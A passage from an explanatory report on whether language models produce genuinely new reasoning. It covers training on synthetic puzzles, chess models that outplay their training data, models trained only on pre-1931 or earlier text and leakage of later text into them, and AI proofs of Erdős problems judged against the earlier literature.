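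They also compared the structure of correct school solutions with the structures in zoo problems. Solutions to short problems mostly repeated known structures, while solutions to long ones were more often new. This is weak evidence of new reasoning, because a correct solution has to follow the structure of its problem, and long problems have far more possible structures than short ones.

### Adding midtraining

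Zhang and colleagues also tested whether midtraining helps when total computation stays the same. In their midtraining, the model learned from worked solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations before practising on such problems itself.

They put the two kinds of training on a common scale by estimating how much compute each uses. They estimate that reinforcement learning takes 5/3 as much compute per token as ordinary training, because the computer also has to generate each attempt and compare the model with a reference copy. A run with 102,400 problems, six attempts at each and up to 2,048 tokens per attempt therefore takes as much compute as midtraining on about 2.1 billion tokens.

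On the hardest unseen problems, with 15 to 20 operations, midtraining followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. Results were best when most of the computation went to reinforcement learning. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, which were in the midtraining data, giving midtraining a larger share of the computation worked better.

With about four times as much computation or more, however, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems, although combining it with midtraining still gave the highest pass@1. Midtraining may therefore be a faster way to reach the edge of competence without being necessary.

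### Practising combinations that no worked solution shows

Song, Zhang and colleagues tested new combinations in ordinary English in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (October 2026). In their puzzles, the solver must work out which floor of a tower each person lives on. A clue might be that Zoe lives 3 floors above Ella, or it might refer to someone indirectly, as in "Ava's best friend".

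The midtraining data contained worked solutions to 200,000 puzzles. The solutions included phrases such as "the person on the highest floor" and "the best friend of the person on floor 19", but never the combination "the best friend of the person on the highest floor". The researchers left three families of such combinations out of this data, then included them in the puzzles for reinforcement learning, where the only feedback was whether the model's answers were right.

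They trained a model with 124 million parameters and tested it with 64 attempts at each of 1,024 puzzles. To calculate pass@k from *n* attempts, *c* of them correct, they used this formula:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, so the fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen attempts are wrong. If 4 of 64 attempts are correct, pass@16 is 69%. The table gives the results for their best model with conventional, separate training stages.

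| Test puzzles | pass@1 before | pass@16 before | pass@1 after | pass@16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combinations, 8–9 people | 1.9% | 12.8% | 24.5% | 73.5% |
| New combinations, 10–11 people | 0.03% | 0.4% | 16.9% | 64.8% |
| New combinations, 12 people | 0% | 0% | 5.6% | 35.9% |

Before reinforcement learning, the same model solved 87% of puzzles with 8 or 9 people on the first attempt when the puzzles used only familiar phrases. As in the letter puzzles, learning the parts from worked examples was not enough for the model to combine them reliably. But it sometimes found a solution, and it learned from those successes.

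The model had practised the combinations in the first two rows, so they were no longer new by the final test. The 12-person puzzles are a stricter test, since neither the midtraining data nor the practice puzzles had more than 11 people. Before reinforcement learning, the model failed all 65,536 attempts at them. We can therefore estimate with 95% confidence that it would have solved at most about 5% of them even with 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it solved 36% with 16 attempts each. This improvement is hard to explain as a small gain in reliability, although the larger puzzles still use familiar operations.

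A model's success before reinforcement learning also did not reliably predict what it could learn. A version with slightly different midtraining started at 2.1% on the puzzles with 8 or 9 people and reached only 12.2%, half the final score of the model in the table. Song and colleagues got higher final accuracy on all three tests by mixing the training stages, which is the main subject of their paper.

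### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

A model trained without any rewards can also do better than the people who produced its training data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the moves in human chess games from an online server. The researchers knew every player's rating and could exclude the strong players, although the games were not artificial. The models received neither the rules nor a picture of the board.

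Models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500, but only at a low "temperature", a setting that makes a model choose its most probable move almost every time. At higher temperatures, they chose less probable moves more often and played worse.

This happens because different players make different mistakes. Suppose that in some position each of many weak players finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise chooses among five blunders, each with a probability of 12%. A model that imitates them exactly will also find the best move 40% of the time. But if it always plays the most common move, in effect letting the players vote, it will find the best move every time, because their errors are spread over five different moves.

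Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, exact imitation can't do better than the best player, because its expected result is the average of all the players' results. Sampling at low temperature can beat the best player if the most common choices are good enough. In the actual games, it helped mainly by greatly improving play in a few positions, where a typical player might have blundered.

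Voting doesn't help when players make the same mistake. If 60% of them choose the same blunder, a model at low temperature will always choose it too. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, and the researchers suggest this was because the players' moves were too similar. Their opening and endgame moves did vary less than those of weaker players.

The chess models played better than the players in their training data, but this doesn't mean they invented anything. Most positions after the opening were new, so the models had to generalize, but the theory attributes their strength to good moves that the players already tended to find. The researchers say that removing errors is not evidence of "novel abstract reasoning". Voting is also a simple way to picture what Yue and colleagues found, since it can turn an answer that a model gives 40% of the time into one it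 gives every time.

### What artificial corpora leave out

Most of these models had between 50 and 124 million parameters, about the same size as the models in the retraining experiments on grammar, so it is again unclear whether the results hold for larger ones.

The tasks are narrow too. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained on arithmetic had a vocabulary of only 2,200 tokens and was trained only on problems in a few settings, so it could learn about schools only from school problems. A model trained on the web will have seen schools mentioned in millions of documents before it is given a word problem about them. We therefore can't infer from the 1% threshold how much exposure such a model would need.

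Web text also supplies indirect evidence, of the kind that helped models learn "a beautiful five days", that an artificial corpus may lack. Failures on artificial data may therefore lead researchers to underestimate what web-trained models can do. Successes show that a kind of training can extend an ability, at least to longer versions of a familiar task, but not that a leading model produced a particular result, such as a mathematical proof, in the same way.

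Even when researchers know every training example, they still have to define what counts as new. A problem with 15 operations contains shorter chains of reasoning that resemble training problems. Zhang and colleagues also removed only exact duplicates, so a test problem with 10 operations could have the same structure as a training problem and differ only in its numbers.

Researchers can be less certain about what the training data contains once they add natural text. Song and colleagues pretrained their model on 20 billion tokens, mostly from the web, before training it on puzzles. This taught it ordinary English, but the "omitted" combinations were left out only of the worked solutions, and the web text may well have included phrases like "the best friend of the person on the highest floor".

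## Training only on text written before a given date

Researchers can also exclude material from natural text by training a model only on what people wrote before a chosen date. If the text is all from before 1931, it can't include a Python program or the answers to a modern exam, because neither existed. Comparing a modern model's results on exams from before and after its release relies on the same reasoning, but over months instead of decades. The reasoning holds only if no later text gets into the training data.

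### talkie and its modern twin

The largest test of this idea so far began in April 2026, when Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented a model with 13 billion parameters in *Introducing talkie* (2026). They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They stopped at the end of 1930 because US copyright has expired on works up to that date. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of web text.

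They then gave HumanEval, a collection of short Python problems, to a series of such pairs. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than their counterparts, whose training data included code from the web. The old-text models' scores rose slowly with more training computation, and all their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt.

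In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes text with a shift cipher, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the encoder and changed "+ 5" to "- 5". With the letters numbered from a = 0 to z = 25, the encoder adds 5 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 26. It turns "y" (24) into "d" (3), because 29 leaves a remainder of 3. To decode "d", we subtract 5 from 3 to get −2, and Python gives the remainder of −2 divided by 26 as 24, which is "y" again.

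Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The change was not a random edit that happened to be harmless, since the line contains another plus sign, and changing that one would have broken the program. But a model that made the right change only 3% of the time would still have a 95% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts.

Arithmetic books from before 1931 also teach that subtraction undoes addition. The model seems to have combined this fact with a notation it learned from the prompt, which fits the fifth explanation of the leaflet problem, a new combination of learned parts. A harder version of the problem would test whether the model can do more than change a sign. If the encoder multiplied each letter's number by 5 instead of adding 5, the decoder would have to multiply by 21, because 5 × 21 = 105 leaves a remainder of 1 when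 divided by 26.

### What lower scores mean

On standard tests of knowledge, talkie did worse than its twin. Dropping the questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on tests of basic language understanding and arithmetic.

The date of the text may not explain the rest of the gap. According to talkie's documentation, the two corpora also differ in subject matter. Scanning errors are another cause, since all the old text came from paper. In a controlled experiment, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on the output of conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

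Modern wording also puts these models at a disadvantage. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and kept only the questions about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing. They then had Claude rewrite some of these questions in the style of the 1800s, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

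| Model | Text up to | Timeless questions | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| talkie | 1930 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |

On the rewritten questions, the modern models lost 7 to 12 points, TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 gained about 4, and talkie hardly changed. If the rewriting had simply made the questions harder, every model should have done worse.

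Talkie even beats its twin on questions taken from old books. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. When models were scored by the probabilities they gave to right and wrong answers, talkie chose correctly on 39.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions and its twin on 18.2%. On knowledge and inference questions, the scores were 44.0% and 34.1%. When models had to write their own answers, however, those trained on historical text were not competitive with commercial ones.

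Contamination could explain part of talkie's lead, because a cutoff date doesn't exclude test passages written before it. Underwood and colleagues drew many of their texts from Institutional Books, a collection of scanned books from Harvard's library, and talkie's developers used material from the same project. The model may therefore have trained on some of the passages that contain the answers. Underwood and colleagues looked for memorized names in four modern models and found none, but that check can't rule out memorization by talkie.

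### How later text gets in

Levine and colleagues' own results show that talkie knew about events after its cutoff date, although they describe models like it as "contamination-free by construction". When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three New Deal laws, two with the wrong year. Roosevelt was already a well-known politician in 1930, so the model might have guessed his name, but it could hardly have guessed the laws. (The report attributes this knowledge to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier, smaller version in another.) The 13-billion-parameter model also knew some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

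Information from after the cutoff date can still get into the training data, which is called temporal leakage. A catalogue may give a modern document the wrong date, or an old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues also found that AI systems that transcribe scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts into the text. They had trained a program to detect documents containing anachronistic phrases, but it missed some.

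*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes in unusual detail how hard it is to keep later text out of a corpus, in this case 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. A check of the library records found 13 scans from the archive's collections of modern editions, none of which the catalogue's date field had flagged. Searching for modern words or years can also flag text that is actually old. "Telefon" appears in over 72,000 of the documents, and "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914. Scanning software had turned the year 1289 into 1989 in an encyclopedia, and a humorous story from 1905 was set in 1953.

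Kocur estimates that after this filtering, between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus is still text written after the cutoff date that came from one of its two sources, a library of literary works. The same shares of talkie's corpus would be about 100 million to 1 billion tokens. The model trained on letter puzzles learned the missing kind of problem from an even smaller share of its training data. For a test of scientific discovery, a single misdated textbook could matter more than a much larger amount of later fiction.

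Post-training is another source of leakage. To keep modern habits out, Levine and colleagues built the first training conversations from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. But they later used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to converse with it. After this training, one early version wrote in numbered lists like those in web articles. A grader trained on modern text can also leak later knowledge without stating any facts, by rewarding answers that fit how history turned out.

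### Stricter filtering in TypewriterLM

TypewriterLM, which Luo and colleagues released in June 2026, has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Its corpus of 54 billion tokens starts in 1700, and almost 98% of it comes from the Harvard books. The team removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and editors' credits, and built the model's token vocabulary from the old text alone.

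TypewriterLM's post-training is more restrictive than talkie's. A program accepted a response only if all its words appeared in a particular passage from before 1913 or on a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Any number had to be in the passage too. Claude wrote questions for 1,000 such responses, and people checked them for modern knowledge. The team then trained a copy of TypewriterLM to write questions for many more responses, and kept about 288,000 question-response pairs. A modern model helped choose which pairs to keep, but it couldn't add new words to the responses.

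To check the cutoff, Luo and colleagues measured how much descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 surprised the model. The measure is bits per byte:

surprise = −log₂ *P*(description)/number of bytes

A plain English letter takes one byte. If a model gives a 100-letter description a probability of 2<sup>−120</sup>, the surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. At 1.1 bits per byte, the same description would be 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) times as probable. For the historical models, surprise began to rise around their cutoffs and stayed higher afterwards, while for Llama 3.1, a modern model, it stayed flat or fell slightly. Levine and colleagues had seen a similar rise for talkie, mostly for events of the 1950s and 1960s. The rise is good evidence that most of the training text is old, but a few later texts could still have leaked in. Some of the rise may also come from new vocabulary, since a description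 of a television broadcast would be surprising even if the model could predict the event.

Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models about 1,744 of the events. In the table, the higher figure counts all answers with correct details, and the lower figure counts only those that also gave the right year.

| Model | Recall of events before the cutoff | Recall of events after it |
|---|---|---|
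| talkie | 34.5–53.3% | 0.0–0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6–13.5% | 0.0–0.2% |

TypewriterLM could give the year and details of only one in 16 events it was supposed to know about, so the reassuring result in the last column doesn't rule out that it trained on a fair amount of later text. The researchers traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the same mistake. For journals and other series, the catalogue sometimes gave the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s could be dated before 1913.

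A team of economic historians developed Ranke-4B, a family of four-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Comparing these models could help locate the source of an ability. If a model with a 1913 cutoff failed at a task and an otherwise similar one with a 1946 cutoff succeeded, the text from the years between would be the first place to look.

### Could a model discover general relativity?

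At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model with a cutoff of about 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* quotes Hassabis as saying that this would be a good test of general intelligence and that today's systems would clearly fail it.

The 1911 cutoff matters because much of what Einstein needed for general relativity was already in print. He had published special relativity in 1905 and, in 1907, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. In 1900, Ricci and Levi-Civita had published the mathematics that Einstein later used for curved space. A model that produced the theory from this material would still have done something extraordinary,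 since Einstein took eight years to get from his 1907 idea to the finished theory.

Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that a modern language model might be able to derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of proposing them. Zahavy divides discovery into three kinds of reasoning: deduction derives consequences from premises, induction generalizes from many observations, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Einstein had too few observations for induction, and nobody can deduce premises, so Zahavy concludes that general relativity must have required abduction.

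The first half of this argument is a plausible account of what Einstein did. The second half is weaker because it assumes that a model can't learn to propose explanations from text, which is what the test is supposed to find out. Old books contain many examples of people proposing explanations for a model to learn from. The argument is still useful for designing the test. If abduction is the hard part, a prompt that includes Einstein's assumptions gives the model most of the discovery.

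### GPT-1900 and other attempts

The most direct attempt so far is Machina Mirabilis, also called GPT-1900, by the independent researcher Michael Hla. The model has 3.29 billion parameters and was first trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla wanted to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity.

The model's best-known answer concerned the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, but only if the light's frequency is high enough. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light comes in separate packets of energy. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. It usually failed, producing plausible phrases from old physics without connecting the observations.

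Even the good answer is weak evidence of discovery, for three reasons. First, the prompts gave the model much of what it would otherwise have had to work out. They presented the puzzling observations, so the model didn't have to decide which of the many unexplained results of its time deserved a new theory. For general relativity, Hla also supplied Einstein's elevator thought experiment, in which a person in a closed elevator can't tell whether gravity or acceleration is pressing them to the floor. Zahavy would count this idea, from 1907, as the jump.

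Training also helped the model. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version trained by reinforcement learning to explain why nineteenth-century physics conflicts with results such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. This version scored 0.58 on an evaluation of such problems, and a later one did better. Some of that score reflects practice in a kind of reasoning that the developer already knew would be needed.

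The cutoff was also less strict than the name suggests. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* states that the standard base model's training data included some text from after 1900, and Hla made a separate version without it. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the starting point for the physics models, had extra training on physics texts from up to 1905. Planck had already proposed in 1900 that matter emits and absorbs energy in fixed amounts, and Hla writes that a sister model, *GPT-1905*, learned about his early work. The idea that light consists of particles goes back to Newton, so it could appear even in a corpus with a perfect cutoff.

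The failures are just as hard to interpret. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, GPT-1900's base model got 23.9% on the harder half of a multiple-choice test of school science, about what guessing would give. talkie scored 35.6%, and Qwen3-4B, a modern model with less than a third as many parameters as talkie, scored 51.6%. A model that can't answer school science questions is unlikely to produce relativity, so GPT-1900's failure to do so is little evidence about larger models. 张 reports that Levine's team also wanted to predict later scientific results with their 1930 model, but found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly, so a successful prediction might have come from later text that leaked into the training data.

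Model size was also a problem in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026), which tested a model on an older scientific revolution, the shift from an Earth-centred to a Sun-centred system. The model had 110 million parameters and was trained on about 30 million tokens whose only astronomy was Earth-centred. It occasionally wrote that the Earth moves, but it never reasoned its way to a Sun-centred system. The paper suggests that the model may have had the relevant ideas but was too small to keep an explanation consistent over several sentences.

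Stray sentences about a moving Earth are not very surprising. Ptolemy, the main authority for the Earth-centred system, discussed the possibility that the Earth rotates in order to reject it, so a model trained on such arguments has also been trained on the idea itself.

A fairer test would need a much larger model. Levine and colleagues planned to release one at the level of GPT-3 in summer 2026. They also estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. At the end of May, the public page for talkie listed only three models, all with 13 billion parameters, and Underwood and colleagues were still testing that size in September.

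Adding more English text would still leave gaps, because Einstein published in German and Ricci and Levi-Civita's work on curved spaces was in French. A mainly English corpus ending in 1911 might lack the mathematics that Einstein had, while one that included other languages would contain more of the ideas behind general relativity. With either corpus, researchers would have to search the text to determine how much of a rediscovery went beyond it.

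## AI proofs of open problems and the search for earlier solutions

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades. The training corpora behind these results are secret, so outsiders search the published literature for earlier solutions instead. If nobody has written down a solution, a model can't have recalled one, which rules out verbatim recall and recall of a paraphrase, the first two explanations of the leaflet problem.

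The literature is an imperfect substitute for a training corpus. It includes papers that a model may never have trained on, and it leaves out synthetic text, practice attempts and users' conversations with earlier models. A complete solution is also only the most obvious thing to look for. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of open problems, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe a spectrum that starts with reproducing a published solution and moves towards applying or recombining known techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research. They warn that even a famous problem may need only a small change to an existing method, and that experts can take time to recognize which kind of solution they have.

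### What a proof checker certifies

Many AI proofs now come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that a successful check doesn't show that the formal statement matches the intended problem or that the result is new. A proof copied from an old paper would also pass.

In practice, a Lean statement may not match the open problem it is meant to express. In May 2026, a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open problems written in Lean. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine statements came from seven problems, and the proofs unambiguously resolved only four of the seven.

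### Lost solutions to the Erdős problems

The 353 problems came from a website that Thomas Bloom, a University of Manchester mathematician, started in 2023 to collect the questions of Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. The site lists more than 1,100 of Erdős's questions. On the site, "open" means roughly that at least one mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

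In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University noticed a problem on the site that looked too easy to be open. Sawhney asked ChatGPT, which pointed to a published solution. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) describes how Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to 11 others. Some OpenAI staff announced the ten results in words that suggested GPT-5 had solved the problems itself. But all ten solutions were already published, so the episode was evidence that the model could search the literature well.

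A similar mistake followed at Christmas. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price posted a GPT-5.2 proof for problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of integers, and presented it as the first fully autonomous AI solution to an Erdős problem. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) quotes Barreto asking everyone on the site to put more effort into searching the literature.

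### The Aletheia study

The user who corrected the claim about problem 333 belonged to a team that had already run its own system, Aletheia, on the whole list. Aletheia is an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, and in December 2025 the team gave it all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports unusually full figures, including the failures.

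| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that the system's own checker considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant to ask | 13 |
| Seemingly novel solutions, early version of the paper | 5 |
| Seemingly novel solutions, version of 5 February 2026 | 4 |

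Mathematicians who mostly weren't experts on the particular problems made a quick first selection, which left 27 candidates for specialists to examine. In 50 of the 63 technically correct answers, the system had solved a version of the problem that missed its point, often because of an ambiguous definition or a mistake in the written question.

Of the 13 problems with meaningful results, Aletheia found apparently new solutions to two and to parts of two others. For five, it found an existing solution in the literature. For the remaining four, it produced its own solution, and people later found an earlier one.

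The team spent longer searching the literature than checking the proofs. They once counted nine apparently novel solutions, and the count fell only because of literature they had missed, not because of errors in the proofs. Feng and colleagues therefore call their classification an upper bound on novelty. They find it plausible that people also discovered the remaining solutions years ago but never published them because they seemed unimportant. They judge that none of the four would make a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of student exercises.

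### "Subconscious plagiarism"

When a model writes a proof that already exists, it may have found the argument independently or reproduced it from training without giving credit. Feng and colleagues call the second possibility "subconscious plagiarism". They searched Aletheia's reasoning logs to see whether it had opened the earlier solutions while it worked, but this check can't rule out that the model remembered them from training.

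Problem 1089 is their most suspicious case. The problem is to find how many points in a space are enough to guarantee a given number of different distances between them. A remark in a 1981 paper contained the answer, though its authors apparently didn't notice that they had solved an Erdős problem. That paper never appears in Aletheia's logs, but its sequel appears many times. Feng and colleagues consider this a very likely case of subconscious plagiarism.

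Google DeepMind trained the model, so the company could in principle search the training data for the 1981 paper, as the Allen Institute's tool searches Olmo's training data. But Feng and colleagues write that they would not be able to detect leakage from pretraining or post-training.

Problem 935, about products of consecutive integers, is the opposite case. Aletheia's solution counted as the fifth "novel" result until Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to the site, pointed out that its construction matched one van Doorn had posted under another problem on 20 November 2025. The post appeared about two weeks before Aletheia's run but after the underlying model's knowledge cutoff, and the logs show that Aletheia didn't open the page. The model therefore can't have learned the construction from the post, although the techniques it used were standard.

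An earlier solution shows that the model wasn't the first to solve the problem, but it doesn't show that the model used that solution. Failing to find an earlier solution also doesn't prove that none exists. The team searched for a precedent to problem 935 and missed one on the website it was studying.

### Problems 397 and 728

Aletheia's solution to problem 397 shows how ordinary the missing precedent can be. The problem concerns the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*, written C(2*m*, *m*), and asks whether only finitely many products of such numbers are equal when all the values of *m* are different. Aletheia found a formula that produces infinitely many equal products. For example:

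C(6, 3) × C(8, 4) × C(100, 50) = C(4, 2) × C(12, 6) × C(98, 49)

We can check this without calculating the large numbers. C(100, 50) is 3.96 times C(98, 49), and 20 × 70 × 3.96 = 6 × 924 = 5,544.

GPT-5.2 Pro, working with a proof system called Aristotle, later found the same solution. Then someone noticed that the problem was essentially a question from the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A forum user had called that question "too easy". Competition questions and their solutions are common on the web, so recall is a plausible explanation, though nobody has confirmed it.

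Nobody has found an earlier solution to problem 728. The problem is to determine how large the gap *a* + *b* − *n* can be when *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)! exactly, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. For example, when *a* = 7, *b* = 5 and *n* = 10, the gap is 2, and 10! × 2! is 12 times 7! × 5!. Erdős wanted to exclude easy examples in which *a* or *b* is very large.

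In January 2026, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to find a proof that the gap can grow in proportion to the logarithm of *n*, and Aristotle produced a version in Lean. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, explains the proof, which has three main steps:

1. Set *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k*, so that the gap is *k*. The problem then reduces to showing that C(*m* + *k*, *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*). In the example, *m* = 5 and *k* = 2, and 21 divides 252.
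2. Check one prime number at a time. By a known theorem, the power of a prime *p* in C(2*m*, *m*) equals the number of carries when we add *m* to itself in base *p*. In base 2, 5 is 101, and adding 101 to itself takes two carries, so 252 is divisible by 2² but not by 2³.
3. Show by counting that some *m* produces enough carries for every small prime at once, while none of the numbers from *m* + 1 to *m* + *k* is divisible by an unusually high power of one of those primes. Large primes cause no difficulty.

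Erdős and Carl Pomerance had used similar ideas on related questions. Pomerance had proved that, for any fixed *k*, *m* + *k* divides C(2*m*, *m*) for almost every *m*. The new proof lets *k* grow with *m* and handles a more complicated divisor. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that, as far as anyone knew, the result was not in the literature, although people had found similar results with similar methods. He described the solution as more or less autonomous, after some feedback on a first attempt.

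This is good evidence that a model can extend a known method to a question nobody had answered, which goes further than applying a learned procedure to new numbers but still builds on familiar parts. It is weaker evidence that the question was hard, because Pomerance extended the earlier work to reach similar conclusions after seeing the result.

### How often earlier work turns up

Until mid-2026, Tao and others kept a public register of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It sorted results by how much people had helped and whether anyone had found comparable literature. Jiang and colleagues, who include Tao, counted its entries as of 30 June 2026.

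| Category | Human involvement | Comparable literature | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | Not significant | None identified | 57 |
| AI alongside literature | Not significant | Identified afterwards | 24 |
| AI building on literature | Not significant | Known beforehand | 37 |
| Human–AI collaboration | Significant | Varies | 116 |

The first two rows contain the 81 results for which nobody knew of comparable work at the time. By the end of June, people had found comparable literature for 24 of them, or about 30%. This figure is rough, because a problem can appear in more than one category and the register includes partial, incorrect and unverified solutions. It may also rise as people search further. The counts don't give a success rate, because nobody recorded all the failed attempts.

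A proof with "comparable literature" can still differ from the published one. Problem 281 turned out to have a published solution, but Feng and colleagues note that the AI system solved it in a different way, so its argument may have been new.

### Questions from unpublished research

Using questions whose solutions haven't been published can reduce the risk of overlooking an earlier proof. In *First Proof* (2026), eleven mathematicians released ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had already solved all ten and put the solutions online only in encrypted form before giving anyone interested a week to try the questions with AI.

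These precautions were not enough. Martin Hairer, a team member and Fields Medal winner, had forgotten that an old version of his personal website contained a partial proof of one question, and participants found it in a web archive. Howlett reports that the team had also tried the questions on language models to check that the answers weren't in the training data. That test is weak because models can't reproduce everything they trained on. Typing unpublished questions into the systems also created a risk, which the stricter rules of the second batch addressed.

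The organizers did not grade the first batch. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, counts about five correct solutions from an internal OpenAI model and six from Aletheia. Experts formally graded the second batch, and at least one of four systems produced an acceptable solution to seven of the ten problems.

In the third batch, in October 2026, five systems each had 24 hours to solve ten new problems without human help. ProofCouncil, the best system, solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for a total of $36. The solutions were not online, so recall of the authors' answers is unlikely to explain most of these results.

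The design provides less evidence about originality. The questions had solutions of at most twelve pages, and *First Proof* describes its subject as the last and best-specified stage of research, when somebody has already chosen the question and the framework. In the third batch, referees scored attribution separately from correctness, since a correct proof may still fail to credit the work it relies on.

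### The unit distance problem

Obscurity explains many of the early successes with Erdős problems, but it can't explain success on the unit distance problem. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement used a square grid. If the grid points have whole-number coordinates, a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² and the two steps in each sum can be taken in either order and in either direction. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances. Using other numbers in place of 65 can give more pairs, but the total grows only slightly faster than *n*.

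Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, but in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that some can. For a fixed ε above zero, it constructed ever larger sets of *n* points with at least *n*<sup>1+ε</sup> unit distances. In a version simplified by mathematicians, ε can be about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>. With an ε that small, *n* would need nearly 5 × 10<sup>36</sup> digits for *n*<sup>ε</sup> to reach 2, but the result still disproves the conjecture, which rules out any fixed ε above zero.

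The answer was therefore new, but most of the tools were already known. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are integers and *i* is the square root of −1. Mathematicians had already considered replacing these with other number systems. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians identify the new step as using a sequence of number systems of ever higher degree. The methods for building suitable sequences were also known, and researchers had applied them to coding theory and sphere packing.

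Bloom calls the construction a natural generalization in hindsight, though a highly non-trivial one. Finding it would have required a mathematician to know the relevant number theory, spend serious time trying to disprove a conjecture that most experts believed, and keep working on an approach that looked unpromising. Noga Alon emphasizes that the model did what many excellent researchers had tried and failed to do.

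Timothy Gowers suggests measuring how much new thinking a proof requires by the hints an expert would need to find it. If the shortest useful set of hints is *k* bits long and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2<sup>*k*</sup> + *t*, because the expert could try all 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible hints. "Look for a counterexample" is normally a single bit, but it would count as more than one bit here because so few people expected a counterexample. Another hint would be to try number systems of increasing degree. Gowers guesses that the full set of hints would be fairly short, and shorter than the set for the human proof that nearly solved a related Erdős problem about distances.

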